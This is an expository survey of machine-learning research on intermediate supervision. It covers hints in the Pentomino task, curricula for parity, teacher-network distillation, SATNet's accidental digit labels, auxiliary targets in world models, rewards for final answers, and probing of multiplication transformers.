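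Lepori and colleagues argue that a network can fail to recognise things or, even when it recognises them, fail to compare them. This would explain why their harder task needed both of their targets. The image transformers they trained from scratch didn't clearly separate the two stages.

### More data, or a shorter hint

The network still did poorly with a constant supply of new pictures, so a shortage of examples does not seem to be the only problem. Gülçehre and Bengio trained it without hints on a stream of pictures that never repeated, and its test error was 27.5% after 1,046,000 pictures. A similar network trained repeatedly on 80,000 pictures reached 12.4%. Wen and colleagues saw something similar with parity. The two Pentomino networks also differed in their activation functions and training method, so repetition may not explain the lower error.

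The standardisation layer between the network's two parts mattered as much as the labels. It rescales each of the block network's outputs to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. When Gülçehre and Bengio removed this layer from the network trained on the stream, its error was still 50.1% after 1,580,000 pictures. The network with hints also performed at chance without the layer, even though it had correct labels for every block.

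The network needs the step labels only briefly. In another run, Gülçehre and Bengio used them for one pass through 40,000 pictures and then trained on final answers only. The test error was 39% after the first pass and zero eighteen passes later. The same network trained without step labels did much worse. The labels had moved the weights to a place from which ordinary training could find a good solution.

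They also tried training both parts at once on a weighted sum of the two losses. At first only the shape labels counted, but over 10,000 updates their weight fell steadily to 0.1 and the final answer's weight rose to 0.9. The training loss fell faster than without hints, and the network without hints overfitted. The comparison was fair to the network without hints, because it got 150 trials of different training settings and the network with hints got 64.

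These two runs matter because the main results came from a more restrictive procedure, in which the answer network received only the outputs of a block network already trained to name shapes. Any correct answer had to go through those names. The error of 0.01% shows how well the network can learn once somebody has divided the task in two, but not that a network with other routes available would use this one. In the run with a single pass of hints, the 11 outputs could drift away from shape names afterwards.

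### The guided learning hypothesis

Gülçehre and Bengio's work with shapes was motivated by a broader idea from *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (Bengio, 2012), which proposed that human culture exists partly to get around a difficulty in learning. The connections in a brain change gradually, so a brain presumably improves by small steps, much as gradient descent does. It can get stuck at what Bengio calls an effective local minimum, where learning stalls although much better solutions exist. He argued that abstract concepts are especially hard to discover alone because they require many stages of processing, and artificial networks with many layers were harder to train.

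The "guided learning hypothesis" is that people learn such concepts much more easily when other people's signals act as hints. Two people can look at the same scene while one names something in it, even though nobody can copy the connections of one brain into another. If the listener's brain learns to predict the words, it gets a training signal for the concept behind them. A concept that one person found by luck can then spread, and people can combine it with other concepts. On this view, a population searches for good concepts in parallel.

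The Pentomino results support one step in this argument, since the network learned far better when it received labels for an intermediate concept. They are weak evidence about how people learn. Gülçehre and Bengio remark in a footnote that a person doesn't seem to need the names of the shapes to solve the task, though people already know a lot about shapes in general. The hints were also much denser than anything a parent provides, with a category for each of the 64 blocks in every picture.

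Another result fits the original argument poorly. Part of Bengio's evidence was that unsupervised pre-training, in which each layer first learns to represent its input without labels, had made deep networks easier to train. Gülçehre and Bengio tried several versions of this on the Pentomino pictures, and the test error stayed at about 50% with all of them. In one version, the pre-trained layer could generate valid Pentomino shapes and the full network fit its training pictures perfectly, but it still did no better than chance on new ones. Evidently, a layer that represents shapes well is not enough without a training signal for which differences between them to ignore.

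### Learning the task without hints

The larger network in the table, which had about twice as many hidden units in its block network, reached an error of 6.7% without hints, so "unlearnable" is too strong a word. Gülçehre and Bengio left open whether a network without hints would eventually reach zero error.

Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, showed that a much smaller network could learn the task without hints. It had five fully connected hidden layers of 32, 64, 12, 32 and 8 units, which made it 98.5% smaller than the larger network in the table, and its design did not include the fact that the picture consisted of blocks. They used techniques that had since become common: batch normalisation (which, like the standardisation layer, rescales activations), a newer activation function, the Adam optimiser and better starting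 weights. They report 1% error on the set of 80,000 pictures and, with 486,000 available for training, describe the problem as solved with 100% accuracy. Their rebuilt version of the older network also began to learn without hints, but only after more than 1,000 passes.

With 80,000 pictures, the labels improved on the original network without hints by about 12 percentage points, but would improve on this later one by at most one point. The size of the benefit depends heavily on how well the network trains without the labels.

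Ramapuram and Webb then made a harder task, in which the network must determine whether all the symbols in a picture can be grouped into pairs of the same type. With eight symbols of four types, ResNet-34, a standard image network, averaged 79% accuracy after 100 million training pictures, and two older networks did no better than chance. A person got 99 out of 100 right. Yet a simple network solved the task easily when given the number of symbols of each type instead of the picture.

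They designed a network called TypeNet, though they could have used those counts as an intermediate target instead. TypeNet measures how closely each part of the picture matches a set of learned types, then adds up the matches over the whole picture. It reached 100% from yes-or-no labels alone. TypeNet has no information about the particular symbols, but its designers knew that counting would help and built that knowledge into the architecture instead of the labels. No network they trained, including TypeNet, fully solved the version with 14 symbols of seven types.

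A network can also judge sameness without first naming the shapes. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer, without hints or a curriculum, on pictures of two Pentomino shapes and tested it on shapes absent from training. Performance depended on "richness", meaning how far the hidden activations move from their random starting point during training. In a "lazy" network, the activations barely change, and training alters only how the network combines them.

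Tong and Pehlevan explain the solution with a simpler version of the task, where each object is a list of numbers z. Some hidden units have opposite weights for the two objects, so they compute v·z₁ − v·z₂ for some vector v. If the objects are the same, the result is zero. Other units have equal weights and compute v·z₁ + v·z₂. The network counts the units with equal weights as evidence for "same" and the others, more heavily, as evidence for "different". For identical objects only the evidence for "same" is left, and for different ones the evidence for "different" usually wins. None of this depends on having met the objects before. For a rich network trained on L different objects, where L is at least 3, they estimate the accuracy on new ones as

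1/2 + 1/2·Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With only five training objects this comes to about 97.5%. For a lazy network, they could only guarantee low error if the number of training objects grows with the square of the length of the list.

They found similar weights in the rich network trained on Pentomino pictures. Their task is easier than the original, with two shapes instead of three and usually smaller pictures, and even the rich network did somewhat worse as the pictures got larger. Still, it can handle shapes it wasn't trained on, which the hinted network of Gülçehre and Bengio cannot be expected to do. A block network with ten shape categories has no category for an eleventh shape, so it must assign that shape to one of the ten or treat the block as empty. It might also assign two different new shapes to the same category. The intermediate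 target made the original task easier to learn, but it also limited the network to a solution that works only for the ten shapes it has categories for.

### Visual Sudoku and an accidental target

The clearest case of step labels determining whether a system had any success came about by mistake. SATNet is a network layer that learns logical rules from examples and passes gradients back to the layers below. The SATNet paper reported that the layer, combined with a convolutional network that read handwritten digits, solved 63.2% of new Sudoku puzzles from pictures. The system seemed to have learned both to read the digits and to apply the rules of Sudoku from solved puzzles alone.

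Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a study that first appeared in 2020, found that the published code also supplied the labels of the digits. The loss covered the whole grid, so it was really a sum of two parts:

L = L_given + L_blank

L_blank is the error on the cells that the system must fill in, and L_given is the error on the cells already filled in at the start. When the input is symbols, L_given is always zero because SATNet passes those cells through unchanged. When the input is pictures, L_given measures the error in the convolutional network's reading of each digit, which makes it an unintended auxiliary loss on a hidden layer.

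Chang and colleagues removed L_given and trained the system ten times with different random starting weights. Accuracy on new puzzles stayed at 97.6% when the input was symbols, but was 0% in every run when the input was pictures. In the picture runs, the convolutional network never learned to read digits better than chance.

Even with L_given in place, average accuracy on new puzzles was 11.9%, because eight of the ten runs failed completely. In the two that worked, the convolutional network learned to read digits quickly, and the system began to solve puzzles only after that. In most of the failed runs, the network took much longer to learn the digits, and the SATNet layer then seemed unable to adapt. This system needed the labels, but they were usually not enough. Chang and colleagues recommend training the digit reader separately before connecting it to SATNet, much as Gülçehre and Bengio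 did with the block network.

In principle, the solved cells alone contain information about the pictures. If a row has one blank cell and the answer is 7, the other eight pictures must show the remaining digits. Other systems have used this information, including a version of SATNet described in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021). This version first sorts the digit pictures into groups without labels, then learns which digit each group represents while it learns Sudoku. It performs about as well as the original SATNet did with the labels.

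*Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports that a transformer which applies its layers repeatedly solved 93.5% of complete boards without digit labels. SATNet's inventors had put the best possible accuracy at 74.8%, because their digit reader was right 99.2% of the time and a puzzle has 36.2 given digits on average, which makes the chance of reading them all correctly 0.992^36.2. The transformer could exceed this limit because it didn't have to read each digit in isolation. If a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7 and the row already has a 7, it must be a 1. A separately trained digit reader can't use that information, so dividing a task into stages may reduce accuracy even when the division is correct.

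Not every network finds such a solution. In the same 2023 paper, a recurrent relational network, which solves Sudoku well from symbols, did no better than random when given pictures.

### Positions as targets in world models

Recent work has applied hidden-layer labels to systems that plan actions. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action. In a latent world model, an encoder turns each picture into a vector, and a predictor estimates the next vector from the current one and the action. To plan, the system tries many sequences of actions in the model and chooses the one whose predicted final vector is closest to the vector of the goal picture. The training objective rewards only accurate prediction of the next vector and some variety among the vectors, so it contains no information about the task.

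In the simplest test in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained a recent model called LeWorldModel on a scene where a white ball bounces around by itself while the system has to steer a red ball to a target. They then measured whether pictures with the red ball in different places had correspondingly different vectors. The correlation was practically zero, compared with about 0.4 for the white ball. The vectors varied a good deal from picture to picture, but they left out the ball that the planner had to move.

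Zhu and colleagues then added a small auxiliary head that had to recover the balls' positions from the vector, and removed it after training. Several white balls look identical, so the target couldn't depend on their order in a list. The team therefore converted each position b into cos(ω·b) and sin(ω·b) for several frequencies ω and summed these over the balls, which gives the same total in any order.

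For four-step plans, the success rate rose from 1.1% to 92.4% with one white ball and from 1.9% to 67.2% with six. The correlation for the red ball rose from about zero to 0.43, although with one white ball the correlation for the white ball fell from 0.42 to 0.33. The head had to stay shallow. With a slightly deeper one, the vectors began to lose information about objects again, perhaps because a deeper head can do more of the computation, leaving less for the encoder to do.

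On four standard tasks, where LeWorldModel already worked, success rose by 2 to 4.8 percentage points. In two of these, it rose even though the correlation between vectors and positions was close to zero with or without the head. The target may have helped there in some way that the correlation doesn't measure.

The choice of quantities to supervise matters too. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, also started from LeWorldModel but used a linear head and supervised only the quantities that determine whether a trial succeeds. In one task, a robot hand stacks cubes, and both the cube and the hand must end up near their goal positions, with the hand within 2 cm. A linear probe on the original model's vectors predicted the hand's position with a typical error of 3.2 cm, too large to distinguish success from failure. Training with a target for the hand reduced the error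 to 0.14 cm.

This large improvement in readability did not raise the overall success rate. The table shows the change in percentage points on 2,000 stacking trials, where the original model succeeded 30.1% of the time. In some trials the cube was already in place and only the hand had to move, and in the others the hand also had to carry the cube.

| Supervised position | All trials | Only the hand moves | Cube must be carried |
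|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | −1.30 | +5.92 | −8.24 |
| Cube | −0.40 | −7.86 | +6.76 |
| Both | +5.05 | +9.08 | +1.18 |

Supervising one position helped with the trials that depended on it alone and hurt the others, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Loss of information can't explain the harm, because the model supervised only on the cube encoded the hand's position more accurately than the original model but was worse at moving the hand to its goal. The planner compares whole vectors, so a position can be easy to read from a vector and still have too little influence on the distance between two vectors. Hara and Suzuki say they haven't identified the mechanism.

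Supervising all the relevant positions raised success by 3 to 5 points on three of the four manipulation tasks and didn't significantly reduce it on the fourth, inserting a pod into a coffee machine. On that task, only the model supervised on the pod's position alone improved. Targets for positions that didn't count towards success made no significant difference. However, these comparisons used only one model per condition, and results can vary widely between models. Five stacking models supervised on both positions, with different random seeds and weights on the auxiliary loss, improved by 1.35 to 11.35 points.

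### Extra memory without a target

A designer might give the network more room to work out its own concepts instead of labelling them. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, tried this with small mazes drawn in text characters. A transformer receives a maze and a series of moves and must give the player's final position. To do so, it has to track the player's position after each move, but the training data contain only the final one.

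Potapov added memory cells to the transformer, with a second transformer to process them. The cells had no labels and no particular arrangement. On all three tasks, the larger network scored lower than the plain one on new mazes: 97.5% against 97.9%, 88.6% against 95.1%, and 86.8% against 88.1%. On the first task, it had learned its training examples perfectly. The extra capacity made the data easier to fit, but the network didn't reliably learn to use the cells to keep track of the maze.

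He then arranged the memory as a grid with the same layout as the maze and had the network update it after every move, again without labels for what the cells should contain. In one version, the part of the network that writes the answer could read both the grid and the original text, and accuracy on the three tasks was 97.8%, 97.6% and 90.5%. In a stricter version, it could read only the grid, so all information about the maze and the moves had to pass through the grid. That version reached 100% on the first two tasks and 97.3% on the third.

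Potapov did not train a network with labels for the memory's contents, so these results can't show whether labels would have improved the unstructured cells, though he suggests they might. The networks also differed in size and design, so the comparison isn't exact. But access to the text seems to have made the grid less useful. This fits the results from the two-part Pentomino network, where the answer network also had no other source of information. When the network had another way to reach the answer, it depended less on forming a good representation in the part designed to hold one.

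## Can easier examples, a teacher network or rewards replace labelled steps?

The program that drew the Pentomino pictures chose the shape in each block, so it could label the steps automatically. For most tasks, someone has to write the labels by hand, and for some tasks nobody knows what the steps are. Researchers have therefore looked for guidance that is easier to obtain, such as easier examples, networks that have already learned the task, and rewards for a correct final answer.

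### Starting with easy examples

A curriculum needs no labels beyond the final ones. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave the method its name and compared it to the continuation methods that chemists use to find the likely arrangement of atoms in a molecule. A continuation method replaces the loss with a family of losses C_t(θ), where θ is the network's weights. C₁ is the real loss, and C₀ is a heavily smoothed version with fewer local minima where training can get stuck. The method minimises C₀, then gradually raises t from 0 to 1, adjusting θ to stay at a minimum. This can lead to a good solution, but isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

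Changing the mix of training examples also changes the loss. If P(z) is the real distribution of examples, a curriculum trains at stage t on

Q_t(z) ∝ W_t(z)·P(z)

where each weight W_t(z) lies between 0 and 1. In the definition that Bengio and colleagues give, the weights never fall and the mix becomes steadily more varied, until every weight is 1 and the network trains on the real distribution.

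Their main test had only two training stages. A network with three hidden layers learned to classify small grey images as rectangles, ellipses or triangles. It trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes, for up to 256 passes in total. The error on new images was lowest when the first 128 passes used the easy shapes. A network trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the extra examples don't explain the gain. Training on the easy shapes alone gave poor results.

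Somebody still has to decide which examples are easy. Squares and circles are an obvious choice, but Bengio and colleagues had no general rule for choosing, and they expected some curricula to be specific to particular tasks.

### Parity with biased bits

For parity, simple arithmetic shows what an easy example is. Suppose each bit is +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of the k bits in the hidden subset. The bits are independent, and each has mean μ. For a bit x_j in the subset, the covariance with the label is

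E[x_j·y] − E[x_j]·E[y] = μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) = μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²)

The first term is μ^(k−1) because x_j appears twice in x_j·y and x_j² = 1, which leaves only the other k−1 bits. A bit outside the subset is independent of the label, so its covariance is zero.

With μ = 0.5, each bit is +1 three times out of four. If k = 3, the covariance between a relevant bit and the label is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The label equals a relevant bit on 62.5% of inputs and an irrelevant bit on 53.1%, so a learner can find the subset one bit at a time. With unbiased bits, μ = 0 and every covariance is zero.

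Larger subsets need a stronger bias. For k = 20, the covariance is about 0.0000014 at μ = 0.5 but 0.037 at μ = 0.95. It falls again as μ approaches 1, because the bits then hardly vary.

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) used this effect in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to compute the parity of 20 of its 100 input bits. When it trained first on inputs with μ = 0.95 and then on unbiased ones, it learned the task within 16,000 epochs. Without the first stage, its accuracy was still at chance after 25,000 epochs.

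During the biased stage, the error on unbiased inputs stayed at 50%, although the network was learning its training data. A biased input contains two or three −1s on average, whereas an unbiased one contains about 50. The first stage therefore reveals which bits matter but includes almost no inputs like those used later. After training switched to unbiased inputs, the error quickly fell to zero, so the first stage had been useful even though the test error had not improved during it.

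Cornacchia and Mossel also proved that a two-stage curriculum makes parity learnable using computation that grows as a fixed power of n, the number of bits, whatever the subset's size k. The better of their two bounds is about n³k⁸. Without a curriculum, the exponent of n grows with k for gradient methods of limited precision. The proof uses a convenient starting point, an unusual loss function and separate training of the two layers. It also assumes access to labelled inputs with any chosen bias.

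In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) removed the last assumption. Their data already contain a small fraction of biased inputs among the unbiased ones, and training starts with the inputs that have few −1s. Finding these inputs requires no knowledge of the hidden subset, and sorting ten million inputs took less than a second on average.

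They proved that for a fixed k of at least 6, when the biased fraction is somewhat below 1/n³, a small network can learn the parity in a number of updates roughly proportional to n. If the same data arrive in random order, no fully connected network of similar size can learn it in that many updates. This impossibility result covers gradient descent with added noise but not ordinary SGD. The theorem is about the number of updates, not the number of examples, and the rarer the biased inputs are, the more data the designer must collect to have enough of them.

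In experiments with a parity of 5 bits out of 100, the curriculum saved the most data when 1% of the inputs were biased. When half were biased, random order already worked well, and the curriculum increased the number of updates.

Neither result extends to every function. The curriculum hardly helped on the sum of a two-bit parity and a six-bit parity. On the sum of a five-bit parity and a separate six-bit one, it helped only with the five-bit part. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions for which the easy examples are misleading. The label follows one parity when few bits are +1 and a different one when many are, so the first stage teaches the network the wrong subset of bits. They proved that every curriculum with a fixed number of stages fails on some function of this type.

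The curriculum also doesn't specify which intermediate steps the network should learn. In the proof by Abbe and colleagues, the first stage makes the weights from all the relevant bits nearly equal and leaves the others close to zero. Every hidden unit then responds to the sum of the relevant bits, and the output layer learns which sums are odd and which are even. The running parity that Wen and colleagues wrote out in their traces doesn't appear in this network.

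### Copying a teacher's hidden layer

A network that has already learned a task can supply a target for every input without extra labelling. In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014) added a target for a hidden layer to help train students that were thinner than the teacher but had more layers, since such networks were hard to train at the time.

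They called the teacher's chosen hidden layer the hint layer and the matching layer of the student the guided layer. The teacher's layer is usually wider, so the student gets a temporary extra component, a regressor r, that predicts the teacher's activations from its own. Training then has two stages:

1. The student's lower layers and the regressor minimise ½‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖², where u(x) is the teacher's hint layer for input x and v(x) is the student's guided layer.
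2. The whole student trains on the true labels and on a softened version of the teacher's output probabilities. The weight on the teacher's outputs falls gradually, and the hint loss is no longer part of the objective.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the teacher had five layers and about nine million weights and classified 90.2% of new pictures correctly. A student with 19 layers and 2.5 million weights reached 91.6%. The hints mattered most for very thin networks. When networks were limited to 30 million multiplications per picture, ordinary training failed beyond five layers, and distillation from outputs alone worked only up to seven. With hints, a 13-layer network could learn.

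The first stage affects the final student only through the weights it produces. The hint seems to have given the student a better starting point, much like the single pass of shape labels in the Pentomino experiment.

Romero and colleagues also tried training the middle layer on the class labels instead of the teacher's activations. They did this in two stages and in a single combined loss, each with and without the teacher's outputs, and the 19-layer student failed to learn in all four versions. It did learn when they applied the class labels to every layer, but it reached only 88.2% accuracy. A middle layer that must already predict the class may discard details that later layers need. The teacher's activations seem to have been a less restrictive target because they came from a layer that was itself only partway to an answer.

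The designer chooses which differences between pictures matter when the targets are shape names, but a teacher network's targets depend on what it happened to learn. If the teacher recognised boats partly by the water around them, the hint loss would reward the student for representing water, and the designer might not notice. The student need not copy the teacher unit by unit, as long as the regressor can predict the teacher's activations from the student's, and it can move away from the teacher in the second stage. But no person has named the concepts in the hint layer, so a successful student is no easier to check than its teacher.

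The method also needs a teacher that has learned the task. On CIFAR-10, the teacher was a wide and fairly shallow network that could learn from class labels alone. Its hint then helped a second, harder-to-train network learn the task.

### Learning from a half-trained teacher

Parity gives a clear example of why a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a teacher with 50,000 hidden units to compute the parity of 6 bits out of 100. Its accuracy stayed near chance for almost ten million steps, then rose sharply. A student with only 100 hidden units had to learn from the teacher's outputs.

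A perfect teacher helps the student little, because its outputs just repeat the correct labels. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore trained the student on an earlier saved copy of the teacher for a million steps, then switched to the final one. They tried copies from the beginning, middle and end of the sharp rise in the teacher's accuracy, at 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. The student reached 100% accuracy only with the middle copy.

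At that point, the teacher's outputs correlated much more strongly with each of the six relevant bits than with the other 94. These correlations faded as the teacher improved. Panigrahi and colleagues had also made the outputs nearly all-or-nothing, so the student couldn't learn much from the teacher's degree of confidence. Since correct parity labels don't correlate with any single bit, the useful signal must have come from the teacher's mistakes.

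The half-trained teacher makes single bits informative by changing the labels, much as a biased input distribution does by changing the inputs. In the theoretical analysis, the teacher's outputs after its first phase have a correlation of at least order 1/k with each relevant bit and much less with the others. The student can therefore identify the relevant bits from a number of examples that grows roughly as k². Learning them from the true labels takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, or 100⁵ (ten billion) for this task. A nearly perfect teacher with error ε leaves correlations of at most order ε, and detecting them takes at least about 1/ε² examples.

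The teacher supervises only the student's output, so the student has no intermediate target in the strict sense. The guidance comes from the order in which the teacher learned. This method didn't require knowing the hidden subset, but it did require training a teacher 500 times as wide as the student until it found the subset, and saving a copy at the right moment.

Panigrahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers that filled in missing words in sentences from an artificial grammar. The most useful early teacher was the one that relied most on the few words next to the gap. A student that learned from a series of saved teachers later made better use of distant words, and a linear probe recovered the grammatical structure from it more accurately. Accuracy also improved for a student trained on Wikipedia and books. Neighbouring words seem to be the easy features in these tasks,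 but the evidence is less direct than for parity, where the relevant features are known exactly.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Many language models now learn to reason through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks only the final answer. Every step in a reasoning trace therefore receives the same credit, whether or not it was useful.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analysed when this is enough in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* In their model of training, the network can already carry out a fixed set of simple operations and has to learn which one to choose at each step of a trace. For long addition, it might be able to add two digits and a carry but still have to learn which digits to add next.

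Their central quantity is the task-advantage ratio. For an operation at a given step,

ρ = P(correct answer | the model chooses it) / P(correct answer | the model does not)

They proved that the expected change in the operation's score, which determines how likely the model is to choose it, is proportional to

P(chosen | correct answer) · (1 − P(chosen)) · (1 − 1/ρ)

So training favours the operation when ρ is above 1 and suppresses it when ρ is below 1. If choosing it raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, then ρ = 1.5 and the last factor is 1/3; if choosing it halves the success rate, the last factor is −1. The whole expression equals P(chosen | correct answer) − P(chosen), so training favours an operation to the extent that it is more common in successful traces than in all traces.

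The main positive theorem assumes that the right operation at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, that every wrong one has a ratio below 1, and that this remains true as the model improves. Under these assumptions, training finds the right sequence, and the number of updates grows roughly as T² for a trace of T steps. The number of updates is also proportional to 1 + 1/α, so learning is slow when α is small.

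For parity, the advantage α is tiny. Suppose the model reads n bits in order and is at first equally likely to include each one in the running product or skip it. Choosing correctly at one bit doesn't raise the chance of a correct answer unless the other n − 1 choices are also right, because any wrong subset gives the correct answer half the time. So α is 1/2^(n−1), or about two in a billion for n = 30. Training with a reward for the final answer therefore has the same problem as training with a label for it.

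Barzilai and colleagues contrast this with tasks where the model can recover from some errors. If each wrong step s multiplies the chance of success by λ_s < 1, then α is at least the smallest value of (1 − λ_s)/λ_s. For example, when every wrong step halves the chance of success, α is at least 1, regardless of the trace's length. They argue that ordinary reasoning problems are more like these tasks than like parity. This is plausible for mathematics and programming, but it is still an assumption.

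The theorem also doesn't account for failed attempts. Training uses only successful traces, so the model must keep trying until it produces one. If it chooses correctly half the time at each of 20 steps and every error halves its chance of success, it succeeds about once in 315 attempts. If every error is fatal, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, even though each right choice then has an enormous advantage over a wrong one.

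### Do final scores contain enough information?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares a dataset that records a reward for every step with one that records only the total for each attempt. Its method fits a function r̂ that assigns a reward to each step, so that the rewards in each recorded attempt add up to something close to the known total. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use r̂.

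They proved that the error in the estimated value of any strategy is at most about

T^(3/2) · √(C·log(M/δ) / N)

where T is the number of steps, M the number of candidate reward functions, N the number of recorded attempts and δ the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage: the largest factor by which the strategy takes some action in some situation more often than the recorded attempts do. Up to factors that are polynomial in T, totals are therefore as good as step rewards, provided that C is not too large.

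C concerns single steps, not whole attempts. Suppose each recorded attempt consists of 20 random choices between two actions, and the new strategy always chooses the first. The new strategy is 1,048,576 times as likely as random choice to produce its whole sequence of actions. But at any single step it is only twice as likely to choose the first action, so C can be as low as 2.

This works only if different histories can lead to the same situation. For a language model, the situation is usually the entire text so far, which differs for every history. At the last step, C is then as large as the factor for the whole sequence, and the guarantee becomes much weaker. It may still apply if a short summary of the text, such as a running total, contains everything that matters for the remaining steps.

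The theorem is also about how much data is needed, not how hard it is to find r̂. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step rewards in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. Parity fits that conclusion, because a few dozen final labels are enough to identify the hidden subset, but gradient descent can't find it.

Final rewards can also produce step labels if the model can continue from any point in a trace. The "advantage" of a step is the average reward after taking it minus the average reward from the point just before it. Jia and colleagues proved that these advantages, calculated for any strategy, can serve as ideal step rewards. On average, the old strategy's advantages along a new strategy's path add up to the difference between the two strategies' rewards, so increasing this sum increases the new strategy's reward. *AutoPSV* (2024) describes a related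 method, in which a model learns from final answers alone to estimate the chance that a partial solution will turn out right. A sharp drop in this estimate marks the first wrong step.

Automatic labels derived from final rewards measure whether a step helps, not whether the designer intended it. If a model often makes an error and later cancels it, the error may look harmless. Human labels can rule out such a route, but these automatic labels can't do so reliably.

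### What a pretrained model changes

Pretraining can give a model much of what it would otherwise have to learn from step labels. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, one that writes long chains of reasoning and one that usually answers briefly. They divided the long chains into episodes, roughly one for each round of checking, and gave the brief version the first k episodes as a hint. For each problem, they recorded the smallest k that led to the right answer.

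On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the brief model solved 36–50% of the problems without a hint. Of the rest, it solved 23–33% with a few episodes and 33–60% with the full chain. Success with the full chain is weak evidence of ability, because the chain may already contain the answer. Success with a shorter hint is stronger evidence, and most of the useful shorter hints came within the first 25 episodes.

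Giving the model more of the chain did not always help. For 68–75% of the problems, it succeeded with some number of episodes and then failed with a larger number. Some later episodes may have distracted it, and some early successes may have been luck, since each additional hint gave it another chance.

Fan and colleagues then trained several long-reasoning models on 1,000 problems, with traces cut to the shortest length that had worked. The 4B model wrote 34% less text across five mathematics tests, and its average accuracy fell from 59.3% to 56.4%. It lost almost 12 points on one competition. Many written steps were therefore unnecessary for a model that already had the relevant skills, but some were needed.

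A model trained on final rewards can build on such skills only if it is good enough at the start. Barzilai and colleagues show this with a two-step task. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and at each step the model writes 1 or 2. Writing 1 twice is always correct, while writing 2 twice is correct only when the prompt was 1. Let p be the initial probability of writing 1 at either step. The model succeeds with probability p if it writes 1 first and (1 − p)/2 if it writes 2 first, so writing 1 first is better only if p > 1/3. Above that threshold, training leads to perfect accuracy. Below it, the model learns to write 2 every time, and its accuracy settles at 50%.

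The task is artificial, but the same problem could occur elsewhere. Rewards strengthen a poor method when it sometimes earns the reward and the model is bad at the right one. More training makes this worse, because the model stops trying the right method. When the model already takes the right steps fairly often, and each step raises its chance of success, rewards for the final answer can teach it to take them more reliably.

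Step labels may then be needed only to bring the model to that point. In the parity example, if the model chooses correctly at each of the other bits with probability q, the advantage of a right choice is q^(n−1). For 30 bits, this is about two in a billion at q = 0.5 but 0.23 at q = 0.95. A model that has learned from labelled traces to be right 95% of the time at each bit could therefore improve from final rewards alone, although the same rewards would have been almost useless at the beginning.

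## Does the network compute its answer through the supervised concept?

Step labels, curricula and rewards can all make a network more accurate, but accuracy doesn't show how it reaches its answers. Bai and colleagues examined the internal workings of small transformers that had learned to multiply two four-digit numbers with intermediate targets, and compared them with networks trained only on the answers, which never learned the task.

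### The running sum in four-digit multiplication

Long multiplication can go column by column, starting from the right. Let a₀ and b₀ be the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the digits before them, and so on. Column k of the product adds up every aᵢ·bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry r from the previous column. The running sum is this total:

ĉ_k = Σ_(i+j=k) aᵢ·bⱼ + r_(k−1)

Its last digit, ĉ_k mod 10, is the digit c_k of the answer, and the rest, ⌊ĉ_k/10⌋, is the next carry. For 12 × 34:

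| Column k | Products | Carry in | ĉ_k | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1×4 + 2×3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The networks write the last digit first, so for 408 they write 8, 0, 4. The digits already written don't determine the carry, because a 0 in column 1 could come from a total of 10, 20 or 30. The network has to compute the carry again from the earlier products. With two four-digit numbers, column 3 adds four products, and the carry into it depends on six products from earlier columns.

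Bai and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 multiplications. When trained on answers alone, a network of this size got about 81% of the individual digits right but at most about 1% of the complete products. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. Bai and colleagues cite a much larger model, with two billion parameters, that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

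A two-layer network trained with a method called implicit chain of thought got all 1,000 test problems right. The network first trains on full written working, which for 12 × 34 lists 48, 360 and their total, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers delete eight more tokens from the start of the working, until the network has to produce the answer directly from the two numbers.

The other successful method used no written working. Bai and colleagues attached a linear probe to two of the four heads in the second layer and trained each probe to output ĉ_k when the network predicts digit k:

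L_aux = ½·Σ_h ⅛·Σ_k (w_h·A_(h,k) − ĉ_k)²

A_(h,k) is the output of head h at digit k, and w_h contains the probe's weights. With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer network reached 99%.

The network trained only on answers got stuck on the middle digits. It quickly learned the last two digits, c₀ and c₁, and the first, c₇, which probably depends mostly on the leading digits of the two numbers. It eventually learned c₂ but never learned c₃ to c₆. The loss on these digits still produced gradients, unlike in the parity theorems, but following them brought no improvement. With the auxiliary loss, the network learned the same three digits first, then c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅.

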